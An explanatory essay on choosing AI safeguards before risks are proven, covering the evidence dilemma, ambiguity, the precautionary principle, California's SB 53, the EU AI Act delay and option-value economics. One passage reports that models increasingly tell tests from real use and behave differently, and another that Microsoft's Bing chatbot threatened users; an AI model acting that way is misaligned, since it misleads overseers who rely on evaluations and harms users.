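# Choosing AI safeguards under deep uncertainty: when to act before proof, and how to check whether risk has moved elsewhere

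## What does it mean to choose an AI safeguard before the risk is proven?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to lower a risk from artificial intelligence. It may be technical, such as a filter that blocks certain requests, organisational, such as releasing a new model to a small group of users before the public, or legal, such as a duty or a ban. Governments and developers often have to choose a safeguard before anyone can show how large the risk is or how well the safeguard works. This is hardest for general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, such as chatbots and image generators, because nobody can list in advance all the uses people will find for them.

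### The evidence dilemma

The usual name for this difficulty is the "evidence dilemma", which comes from the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments initiated this scientific assessment after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The 2026 edition explains that acting too early may lock in an ineffective or even harmful measure, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report does not recommend a policy or rank the two dangers.

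A safeguard adopted before a risk is proven may turn out to be harmful, leaving someone worse off than no safeguard would, or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard mostly wastes effort, but it can be hard to remove once firms and officials have built their routines around it. A safeguard can also become less effective as technology changes. For example, some governance schemes decide which models need extra checks by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since learned to make models more capable by letting them use more computing power while answering, and a threshold based only on training may miss that.

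Evidence arrives late partly because AI systems keep changing while researchers study them. Writing for the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced results for a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach, and he had to add a note about them. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl later explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were adding interim updates because a yearly report could not keep up. Studies of harm take even longer because researchers have to collect and compare cases, and many users may have moved to a newer system by the time the results appear.

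Tests run before release are poor predictors of how a model will behave in real use, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Many tests do not measure the ability they are named after, because a model can often use a shortcut to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in the two. Other faults appear only in use. In one experiment, language models tuned to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a regulator who saw only the scores would have missed the problem.

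Developers hold much of the existing evidence. They know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and they have internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can examine. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting a model from theft. But it means a government may be waiting for an answer that a developer already has, and it will not get that answer unless someone obliges or persuades the developer to disclose it. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures to require or encourage disclosure, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

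The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major statute takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. If a government starts to legislate only once a risk is proven, those years are added to the time it spent waiting for proof. People disagree about how much proof a government should require before it acts.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

People use "uncertain" for several different conditions. The oldest relevant distinction between them comes from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where the decision-maker knows, from calculation or past statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances. For example, an insurer cannot tell which house will burn but knows roughly how many will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation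 is too unlike any other.

Choosing AI safeguards involves both risk and uncertainty in Knight's sense. A developer who runs thousands of requests of a known type through a filter learns how often it fails, so the developer faces risk for requests of that type. A legislature deciding whether to permit a new kind of system faces uncertainty, because it has no set of comparable past decisions from which to estimate the odds.

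Knight also thought that the distinction made no practical difference to a person facing a single isolated decision. Such a person turns an opinion into a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and treats it like any other probability. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, gave a reason to doubt this. Suppose there are two urns with 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if you draw a red ball. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn. Most people still prefer it when the prize is for drawing a black ball instead.

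No set of probabilities can produce both choices. The first implies that red is more likely in the known urn than in the unknown one, and the second implies the same of black. But the chances of red and black in each urn must add up to one, so if red is more likely in the known urn, black must be less likely there. Some of the leading decision theorists of the day, including Leonard Savage, made both choices and stood by them after reflection, even though the pattern violates Savage's own axioms of rational choice.

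Ellsberg called such situations ambiguous because people have some information, but too little to trust any one set of probabilities. Many people then act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. This doesn't quite justify precaution, because a minority preferred the urn with the unknown mix, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

Even so, the person in front of the urns knows a good deal, including the colours, the prize and how a draw works. In 2003 three researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, described a condition in which much of that is missing too. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, were studying policies whose effects run for decades. They spoke of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

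- which model describes how the main forces in the situation act on each other
- what probabilities to put on the important unknowns
- how to value the possible outcomes

The definition covers both what people "do not know" and what they "cannot agree" on, and the two need different remedies. Research can reduce ignorance, but it may do little to settle a disagreement about what matters, and people with different models can interpret the same new finding in opposite ways.

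All three parts turn up in decisions about AI. The model of the situation is in doubt because researchers often cannot trace how an AI system gets from an input to an output, and they know even less about how millions of users will adapt to a restriction. On probabilities, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) cites OECD scenarios that run from a plateau in AI progress to an acceleration by 2030. The OECD judged that the evidence could not rule any of them out. Fast progress since then counts against an early plateau, but a legislator still cannot use it to predict what image generators will do in 2029. On values, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among the unsolved questions how to define an acceptable level of risk and how to weigh competing goals when many of the effects are hard to quantify.

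Planners ordinarily forecast first and then pick the best response, but deep uncertainty makes this difficult. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes two ways it fails. Either the parties deadlock because they cannot agree on the assumptions, or they trust one forecast too much and the plan breaks when events depart from it. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that the search for better predictions can itself be counterproductive. Decision-makers need a better decision, and sometimes a choice can hold up under several forecasts that nobody can reconcile.

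### Coverage, strength and net effect

A safeguard's coverage is the share of the risky activity it applies to, and its strength is the share of that covered activity it stops. An image generator that refuses nearly every request to undress a real person has a strong safeguard, but the safeguard covers only requests made to that generator. It doesn't cover the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on a private computer. If nobody changes their behaviour, coverage multiplied by strength gives the share of the whole activity that the safeguard stops.

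Coverage and strength are both harder to measure than they look. To measure coverage, a regulator has to know the total amount of activity, including the part it can't see. To measure strength, it has to choose the right harm. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, which is a weak effect on deception. The effect may be even weaker on the harm of a fake sexual image, because the victim can suffer even when every viewer knows the image is fake.

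Displaced risk is harm that arises elsewhere, in another form or for other people, because a safeguard pushed activity or pressure there. Bengio and colleagues mention that users refused by one service may find another without safeguards, and that a firm may move to a country with looser rules. These routes show that displacement can happen, but not how much of it does.

A safeguard can also do good beyond its target, for instance if small firms copy a rule that binds only large ones. Its net effect is the harm it prevents where it applies, minus the harm it causes elsewhere, plus any benefit beyond its target. Regulators will overrate a safeguard that mostly moves harm around if they count only the harm it prevents where it applies, and they will reject safeguards that would have worked if they assume that all harm moves.

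### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who must decide before the risk is proven can err by adopting a safeguard against a risk that proves small, or by waiting while a large risk causes harm that a safeguard could have prevented. Demanding more evidence before acting makes the first error less common but the second more common.

Mengesha, writing about the warning signs at which AI companies tighten their safeguards, notes that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up undetected. A government that has raised false alarms may therefore find it harder to act when the danger is real.

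The harms of wrongly acting and wrongly failing to act can be vastly unequal. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme example, a proposed treaty under which governments would stop work that materially advances AI towards superintelligence. If they wrongly decline to sign and continue the work, the consequence is human extinction. If they wrongly halt, they forgo economic, medical, scientific and military benefits, and may fall behind countries that do not sign or do not comply. Comparing these outcomes does not settle whether to sign, because people who accept both descriptions can still disagree enormously about how likely extinction is.

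It also isn't always clear afterwards whether a government has made an error, or which one. If it acts and little harm follows, the safeguard may have worked or the risk may have been small. A government can be right about the size of a risk and still choose a measure that does more harm than good.

### A case: sexual images made with AI

For example, a government might want to reduce the number of non-consensual sexual images made with AI. Cheap tools, some sold as "nudify" apps, can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude, and the targets are overwhelmingly women and girls. The market will not correct this on its own, because the makers of the tools do not suffer the harm that the victims do.

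Some of what the government needs to know is not deeply uncertain. Researchers have documented the harm, and large majorities in opinion polls consider making such images deeply harmful. Officials can test whether a given tool refuses a given list of requests. They can also inspect the largest hosting sites and estimate what complying with a rule would cost them.

The scale of the problem is closer to Ellsberg's unknown urn. Bengio and colleagues report that in a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them. That is alarming, but it includes only people who know about the images and are willing to say so. We can't tell from it how many images exist, which tools people used or where they published the results. Reported incidents involving AI-generated content have risen steeply, but this could be due to more harm or more reporting.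 Automatic detection helps little, as one study found that detection tools perform about 50% worse on real deepfakes than on the collections usually used to test them.

What happens next is deeply uncertain because there is no agreed model of how the people who make these images would respond to a rule, or of what freely available tools will be able to do in a few years. Citizens also disagree about how to weigh protecting victims against wrongly removing lawful images, or against checks that would end anonymity for people who have done nothing wrong.

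The government has three options. It can require the largest hosting sites to check consent before they publish sexual images and to keep removed ones from coming back. This rule would be strong but cover a limited share of the activity. It can impose a weaker rule that requires nearly all hosts to act on complaints and toolmakers to block the most obvious requests. This would cover much more of the activity but stop a smaller share of what it covered. Or it can wait a year for a study of how common the images are, which tools people use to make them and where they circulate.

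Each option can go wrong. The strict rule might remove a large part of the harm, or it might send uploaders to smaller sites that answer no complaints. The weaker rule leaves uploaders fewer places to go, but determined users may get round it easily, and the government may think it has dealt with the problem. Waiting could keep the government from imposing a rule aimed at the wrong sites, but it would allow another year of images. The study could describe only how people behave now, because it could not observe their response to a rule that nobody has yet imposed.

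## How much evidence should be required before acting?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published in September 2024, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued that the evidence required depends on how much a policy commits a government to, and that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence of the risk. They did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. They were responding partly to the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill against AI catastrophes that the state's governor was about to sign or veto. They feared that major legislation could do more harm than good if lawmakers did not clearly understand the risk.

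They wanted research on marginal risk, the risk that an AI model adds to what people can already do with older technology. This is sensible, because if a would-be poisoner can find the same instructions with an ordinary search engine, a filter on a chatbot prevents very little. But marginal risk is hard to establish for a harm that has not happened yet. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that, ideally, nobody will ever have evidence of an AI catastrophe in the wild, so a government that insists on such evidence has in effect decided to act only after a catastrophe.

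As a partial answer, Bommasani and colleagues proposed that researchers and officials draw up a blueprint setting out which policy responses should follow which conditions, such as a model gaining a specific dangerous ability. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. The Transformer article supported this idea but, because laws take so long to pass, called for one in advance that would require developers to make if-then commitments of this kind and keep them.

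In July 2025, the same seventeen researchers, joined by three others, dropped their call for a high evidentiary standard. They said policymakers should act even while evidence is missing, because policy can help produce it faster. In 2024 they had thought that disclosure rules needed further study and that a register of capable models might help. Now they recommended requiring major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to both the public and officials. They also wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards and protect outside researchers, who often have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards.

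They kept the focus on marginal risk and the idea of agreeing on responses in advance. They still did not say how much evidence would justify banning or restricting an AI system, so that dispute has not changed since 2024.

### Why the available evidence may mislead

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to the original position in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published between the two statements. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the evidence we have is biased, so a government that waits for evidence will keep neglecting the same kinds of risk.

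One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft released its Bing chatbot in February 2023, users found that it sometimes became aggressive and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers could not learn from them.

Researchers tend to study what they can measure. It is fairly easy to find out whether a language model makes openly hostile statements about a group of people, and to train it not to. Models trained this way still associate groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect and may matter more when a company uses the model to sort job applications. Harms without a precedent are even harder to detect. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart during launch in 1986, and engineers discounted warnings partly because of those earlier successes.

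Financial interests are another concern. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 2024 statement's seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that the statement did not list. A note added that October acknowledged unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The 2025 statement listed company ties for three of the five. A legislator would want to know about these ties, though they don't show that the argument was wrong.

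Casper and colleagues argue that industries have historically used calls for evidence to delay regulation. They present three statements that are hard to tell apart and ask the reader to guess the subject of each. In 1965, a doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. The third statement comes from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047.

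Someone who sincerely wants more evidence of AI risk may use the same words the tobacco industry used to stall. But by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was demanding proof that existed. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. A better test of sincerity is whether the person can name a finding that would change their mind and supports measures to look for it.

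The argument from bias shows that a lack of reported harm should not reassure us much. But it doesn't tell us how much harm goes unreported, so a regulator who tries to correct for the bias has to guess.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues make the dispute easier to settle by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

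A government that doesn't understand a risk may ban the wrong thing, so ignorance can be a legitimate, though not decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. For example, a government might require developers to register any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Computing power is a poor proxy for danger, as critics say, but a registration threshold in the wrong place will make some companies fill in forms unnecessarily, while a ban with the same threshold could keep a harmless product off the market.

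They propose fifteen objectives, none of which assumes that any particular risk is real:

- Governments set up institutes that study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers register their most advanced systems and document nine things in all, counting the registration: intended uses and basic facts about the system, their own risk assessments, assessments by independent third parties, plans to reduce risks, monitoring after release, security measures, use of computing power, and shutdown procedures.
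- Authorities see these documents in full and the public sees a redacted version. Courts may compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors.
- Developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers.

By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen as of February 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute.

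Most of the list is paperwork, which is meant to counter a legal incentive not to look for problems. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent in court can use the document against them. A company that looks for problems and records them can therefore end up worse off than one that never looked. Not looking becomes riskier if every developer has to keep records and a court can see that one of them did much less than the others.

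Casper and colleagues consider two counterarguments. The first is that fifteen duties are too much of a burden. They reply that process rules are usually much cheaper than substantive ones, and that the leading developers have already promised to do the most expensive things on the list. This is a good reply for those developers but a weaker one for small companies, which have made no such promises and have fewer people to do the work. The second is that the information will lead to stricter regulation later. They accept that it might, but only if it persuades policymakers, and they see no reason to protect a democracy from information about the products it uses.

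A more serious problem is that process rules reduce little harm by themselves. A reporting duty that applies to every large developer has very high coverage but almost no strength, because it doesn't stop any of the activity it covers. It helps only if someone reads the reports and can act on them. Developers would also write many of the reports about themselves, which brings back the problem of selective disclosure. Independent assessments would help, but they cost more. And if a regulator can block a release because of a bad assessment, the process rule has become a substantive one.

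### The precautionary principle

People who want governments to act early often appeal to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. In its weak form, it says that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, limits this to cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This weak form settles little because it doesn't say how much evidence is enough. Even someone who demands a high standard of evidence can accept it, since a high standard is still short of certainty.

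Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should regulate whenever an activity might cause serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. Some versions also require whoever proposes the activity to prove that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation creates risks of its own, so the principle forbids every option, including inaction. For example, if a government takes longer to approve medicines, it keeps dangerous ones off the market, but some patients die waiting for a medicine that would have saved them.

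By the same reasoning, the strong principle forbids the strict rule on sexual images for large hosting sites, because the rule might push uploaders elsewhere. The principle also forbids leaving those sites alone. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by limiting the principle to cases where it makes sense to guard against the worst outcome. He took three conditions from John Rawls: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to a result they cannot accept. He added a fourth condition, that the outcomes being considered must be realistic, which rules out merely imaginable disasters.

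These conditions are reasonable, but few decisions about AI clearly meet them all. For the proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligence, there are no reliable probabilities and the worst outcome is clearly unacceptable. But people disagree about whether extinction is realistic, and someone with a disease that better AI might help to cure cares a great deal about the gains. We would have to agree on both points to apply Gardiner's version to the treaty.

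The philosopher Daniel Steel gave a more general answer in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He argued that a precaution should be proportional to the threat's plausibility and severity, and he divided proportionality into consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not forbid the same precaution it recommends. For example, a government that acts on any danger with a scientifically credible mechanism must also check whether its safeguard could cause comparable harm through an equally credible mechanism. If it couldn't, the principle recommends the safeguard, without the paralysis Sunstein described. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

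Steel's principle works only if the standard of plausibility is high enough to exclude some claims. If any story about harm is enough to justify a safeguard, someone can always tell a story about harm from the safeguard too. A government that follows the principle still needs evidence, but it can't demand strong evidence of harm from AI while accepting weak evidence of harm from regulation, or the other way round.

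### Resilience instead of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen researchers, and Sayash Kapoor reject the precautionary principle for AI. According to Casper and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor say in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is meaningless, because there is no past data against which to calibrate the estimate. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they want governments to build resilience instead, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples include strengthening computer security and defences against biological attacks.

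Their case against restriction is partly practical. A government that tries to limit powerful models to a few developers has to stop everyone else from building them, which becomes harder as the cost falls and knowledge spreads. If it succeeds, a great deal may depend on a few companies, and one flaw in a popular model could affect everyone at once. Defenders would also have fewer tools. Resilience helps wherever an attack comes from. A hospital with well-protected computers is safer against attackers who use a restricted model, an open one or no AI at all, and few restrictions protect against such a wide range of attacks. Resilience is also useful if the feared catastrophe never happens.

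This is true of many harms, but only if the damage is small enough to survive and slow enough to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, but criminals can use it without waiting for those organisations to change. Building defences takes years, and governments often do not fund them until after a disaster, so a restriction that only delays an attacker may still be worth having. Resilience also does little for a woman whose face someone has put on a pornographic image, because nobody can undo the harm once the image has spread.

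The two approaches overlap more than they appear to in the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that reducing uncertainty should be a major aim of policy, and to reduce it, a government would probably need some of the process rules that Casper and colleagues recommend.

### California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 combined process rules with substantive ones. Developers of the largest models would have had to write safety plans and undergo outside audits. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down, and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. The state could have sued developers who broke the rules.

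Supporters of California's SB 1047 thought credible forecasts were enough to justify the bill, while opponents wanted observed evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", though he said that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He also objected that the bill left out smaller models that might prove just as dangerous.

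Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and the group proposed an approach of "trust, but verify". Its three leaders all later signed the July 2025 statement on evidence, which helps to explain why the two sets of recommendations are so alike. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, announced in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that he was turning a new bill, SB 53, into a transparency law along the lines the group had proposed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

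SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for those that earn over $500 million a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a guide to the law in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. Each year, large developers must publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, and they must publish a report before releasing a new model. La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic* adds that they must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. The state can fine a company that fails to follow its own plan.

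Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the tech industry lobbied. SB 53 therefore does much less than SB 1047 to stop a dangerous release, but it produces evidence that California did not have when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Its main weakness by Casper and colleagues' standards is that it doesn't require independent audits, so the state relies heavily on what developers say about themselves.

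New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). All three states' laws could still change. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside review of the most advanced models. It would also bring the three states' rules under federal law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two authors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Congress had not passed the bill at the beginning of December 2026.

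### The European Union: postponing the high-risk duties

The EU passed its AI Act and then delayed part of it. The Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or asylum, and these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days before that deadline, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys. The delay did not halt the rest of the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension.

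The EU said it postponed the duties because the technical standards for helping companies comply were late, some countries had not set up enforcement authorities, and keeping the date would have raised costs too much. It did not postpone them on the grounds that the risks were unproven. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that two telecommunications associations wanted an even longer delay, with the duties beginning a year after the standards were ready. In effect, they wanted evidence that companies could comply before the duties began.

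Opponents of the delay asked for evidence about its effects. The European Commission had not done a separate impact assessment, because it considered the amendments technical. It estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, but legislators had no comparable assessment of the harm that might occur in the meantime. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and other civil society groups, objected to this. The EU's data protection authorities, EDPB and EDPS (2026), asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, because AI was changing so quickly.

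A high standard of evidence makes the current law harder to change, so it can work against regulation in one place and for it in another. Opponents of a new law in California demanded evidence that it was needed, while supporters of an existing law in the EU demanded evidence that it was safe to postpone it.

EDRi points out that the delay also gives companies a reason to release high-risk systems early. A system that is already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and a company that sells one unit in time can go on selling identical ones. Many of the postponed duties are process rules, such as keeping records and documenting risks, so the EU will also learn less about these systems in the meantime. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the delay too, but because she thinks that the AI Act demands too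 much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only postponed this problem instead of fixing it.

The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers systems intended for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. In this case the EU could point to victims and widely used "nudification" apps, and it adopted a substantive rule within months. EDRi also objected to this ban, because legislators had rushed it and the AI Act already had a procedure for reviewing its list of bans.

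## When is waiting worth more than acting now?

When a government waits for evidence before acting, harm occurs in the meantime. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out when the evidence is worth that harm. This depends on what the government could still change once it had the evidence, and on whether it would have to wait to get it.

### The value of information and the option to wait

The value of information is how much better someone can expect to do by learning something before making a decision. It is zero if nothing they might learn would change the decision. For example, if a developer would install a cheap filter whatever a study found, they should not pay for the study just to help with that decision.

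Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974 to analyse land development. A developer who waits a year can still build on a forest, but cannot bring the forest back after building. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) studied plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Analysts often compare options by replacing each uncertain quantity with its average. Henry proved that this leads to irreversible choices too often, even for a decision-maker who does not mind taking risks.

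Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that cannot recover the cost of a factory by reselling it may do better to postpone building it, even if it expects a profit, because the price of its product might fall next year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that the two theories are formally equivalent. Waiting is valuable only if the company will learn something it can still act on.

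An irreversible action can still be justified. Keeping an option open always has some value, but the benefits of going ahead may be greater. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) made this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, in reply to a critic who had confused the value of keeping an option open with the overall case for waiting.

### Irreversible rules and irreversible harms

Option value can favour either waiting or acting now, because a regulation and the harm it is meant to prevent can both be hard to undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains that the first kind of irreversibility favours waiting and the second favours acting early. When a government makes power stations install equipment to clean their smoke, the owners cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis makes the policy look better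 than it is by ignoring this sunk cost, and worse than it is by ignoring that some pollution stays in the environment for decades.

Both kinds occur with AI. A company that redesigns its product to comply with a rule cannot recover the expense if the legislature repeals the rule, and the legislature may never get around to it. On the other hand, nobody can recall a sexual image once people have copied it, or an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

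### A two-year example

Suppose a government is considering a safeguard for the next two years. The risk is severe with probability q and otherwise nil. The safeguard costs 15 a year and prevents harm worth 40 a year if the risk is severe. The government learns whether the risk is severe at the end of the first year. For simplicity, a loss next year counts as much as a loss now.

First suppose that the government can repeal the safeguard freely. If it acts now, it gains 40q − 15 on average in the first year. It keeps the safeguard for the second year only if the risk is severe, which has probability q and yields a gain of 40 − 15 = 25. This adds 25q on average, for a total of 65q − 15. If it waits, it gains nothing in the first year and 25q on average in the second. Acting now is better when 65q − 15 exceeds 25q, which means q must exceed 15/40, or 0.375.

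This is the same threshold as for a government that never expects to learn anything, which should act when 40q exceeds 15. The truth is valuable, but it is no reason to wait, because the government will learn it either way. The threshold changes if the rule or the harm is irreversible, or if the government learns the truth only by acting:

| Situation | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Act now if q exceeds |
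|---|---|---|---|
| The government can repeal the safeguard freely | 65q − 15 | 25q | 15/40 = 0.375 |
| It cannot repeal the safeguard | 80q − 30 | 25q | 30/55 = 0.545 |
| It can repeal the safeguard, but an unprotected first year adds a permanent loss of 60 if the risk is severe | 65q − 15 | 25q − 60q = −35q | 15/100 = 0.15 |
| It cannot repeal the safeguard, and an unprotected first year adds the same permanent loss | 80q − 30 | −35q | 30/115 = 0.26 |
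| It can repeal the safeguard, but learns the truth only by acting | 65q − 15 | 0 (for q below 0.375) | 15/65 = 0.23 |

If the government cannot repeal the safeguard, it pays 30 over the two years whatever it learns, and it prevents 80 if the risk is severe. Suppose q is 0.45. Acting now is worth 80 × 0.45 − 30 = 6, so an analyst who compares acting now with never acting would recommend acting now. But waiting is worth 25 × 0.45 = 11.25, so the ability to postpone the decision is worth 5.25.

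A permanent loss has the opposite effect. The government should then act whenever q is above 0.15, even if the risk is probably nil, because repealing an unnecessary safeguard does much less harm than the loss would. When both the rule and the loss are irreversible, the threshold of 0.26 is still below 0.375, but only because the loss of 60 is large compared with the cost of the safeguard. With a permanent loss of 10, the threshold would be 30/65, or 0.46.

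The bottom row describes a safeguard that also produces evidence, such as a filter that records how many dangerous requests it blocks. A government that doesn't adopt it knows no more in the second year, so if q is below 0.375 it does nothing in either year and gains nothing. It should adopt the safeguard at any q above 0.23, even though below 0.375 the first-year cost is greater than the harm the safeguard can be expected to prevent that year. The evidence makes the extra cost worth paying, which is also part of the case for process rules.

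The example also puts a limit on what a study is worth. Suppose the government will learn nothing before the second year unless it pays for a study. With the study, the second year is worth 25q. Without it, the second year is worth 40q − 15, or zero if that is negative. The difference is largest, at about 9.4, when q is 0.375, so the government should never pay more than that for the study. If q is 0.1, the study is worth only 2.5, because it would probably confirm what the government already thinks.

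This reasoning applies to the government that was considering a one-year study of sexual images made with AI. The study alone doesn't justify waiting, since researchers could do much of it with a rule in force. The government would also need to believe that the rule would be hard to withdraw or would hide what the researchers want to observe. It would then have to weigh this against a year of images that the victims can never get back. This makes a strong case for trying a rule that is easy to withdraw, and a weaker one for making every host build an expensive consent-checking system.

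### How sensitive the answer is

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) works through a similar example, in which a pollution rule costs $2 billion. An ordinary analysis estimates its benefits at $2.5 billion, so the government should adopt it. But the damage from each ton of pollution might rise or fall by half, with equal probability, and the government will know which in ten years. If it cannot repeal the rule once adopted, waiting is worth $87 million more than acting now.

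Pindyck then assumed that the pollution disappears from the environment at 1% a year instead of 2%, which made immediate action better than waiting by $162 million. Immediate action was also better, by $98 million, when he kept the 2% rate but assumed the government could recover 90% of the cost by repealing the rule. So people who agree about almost everything in a case like this can still reach opposite conclusions, and a claim that option value favours one side means little without numbers for both kinds of irreversibility.

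He also found that the value of waiting depends only on how things turn out if the news is good. In the two-year example, if the government cannot repeal the safeguard and q is 0.6, acting now is worth 18 and waiting is worth 15. If q is halved to 0.3 and the yearly harm is doubled to 80, the average harm stays the same. Acting is still worth 18, but waiting is now worth 65 × 0.3 = 19.5, because the risk is more likely to turn out to be nil, in which case a government that waited has avoided paying for a useless safeguard.

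The case for acting sooner therefore depends on how much harm to expect while waiting, so a small chance of a terrible outcome is not in itself a stronger reason to act than a large chance of a moderate one. For many catastrophes, the expected harm is still very large. The calculation also assumes that the government cares only about averages, but many people would pay extra to avoid the worst outcome.

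### Learning as time passes

In the two-year example, the government chooses between acting now and acting next year. Several economists have similarly asked how quickly society should adopt AI while still learning about its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that adoption should usually start slowly and then accelerate.

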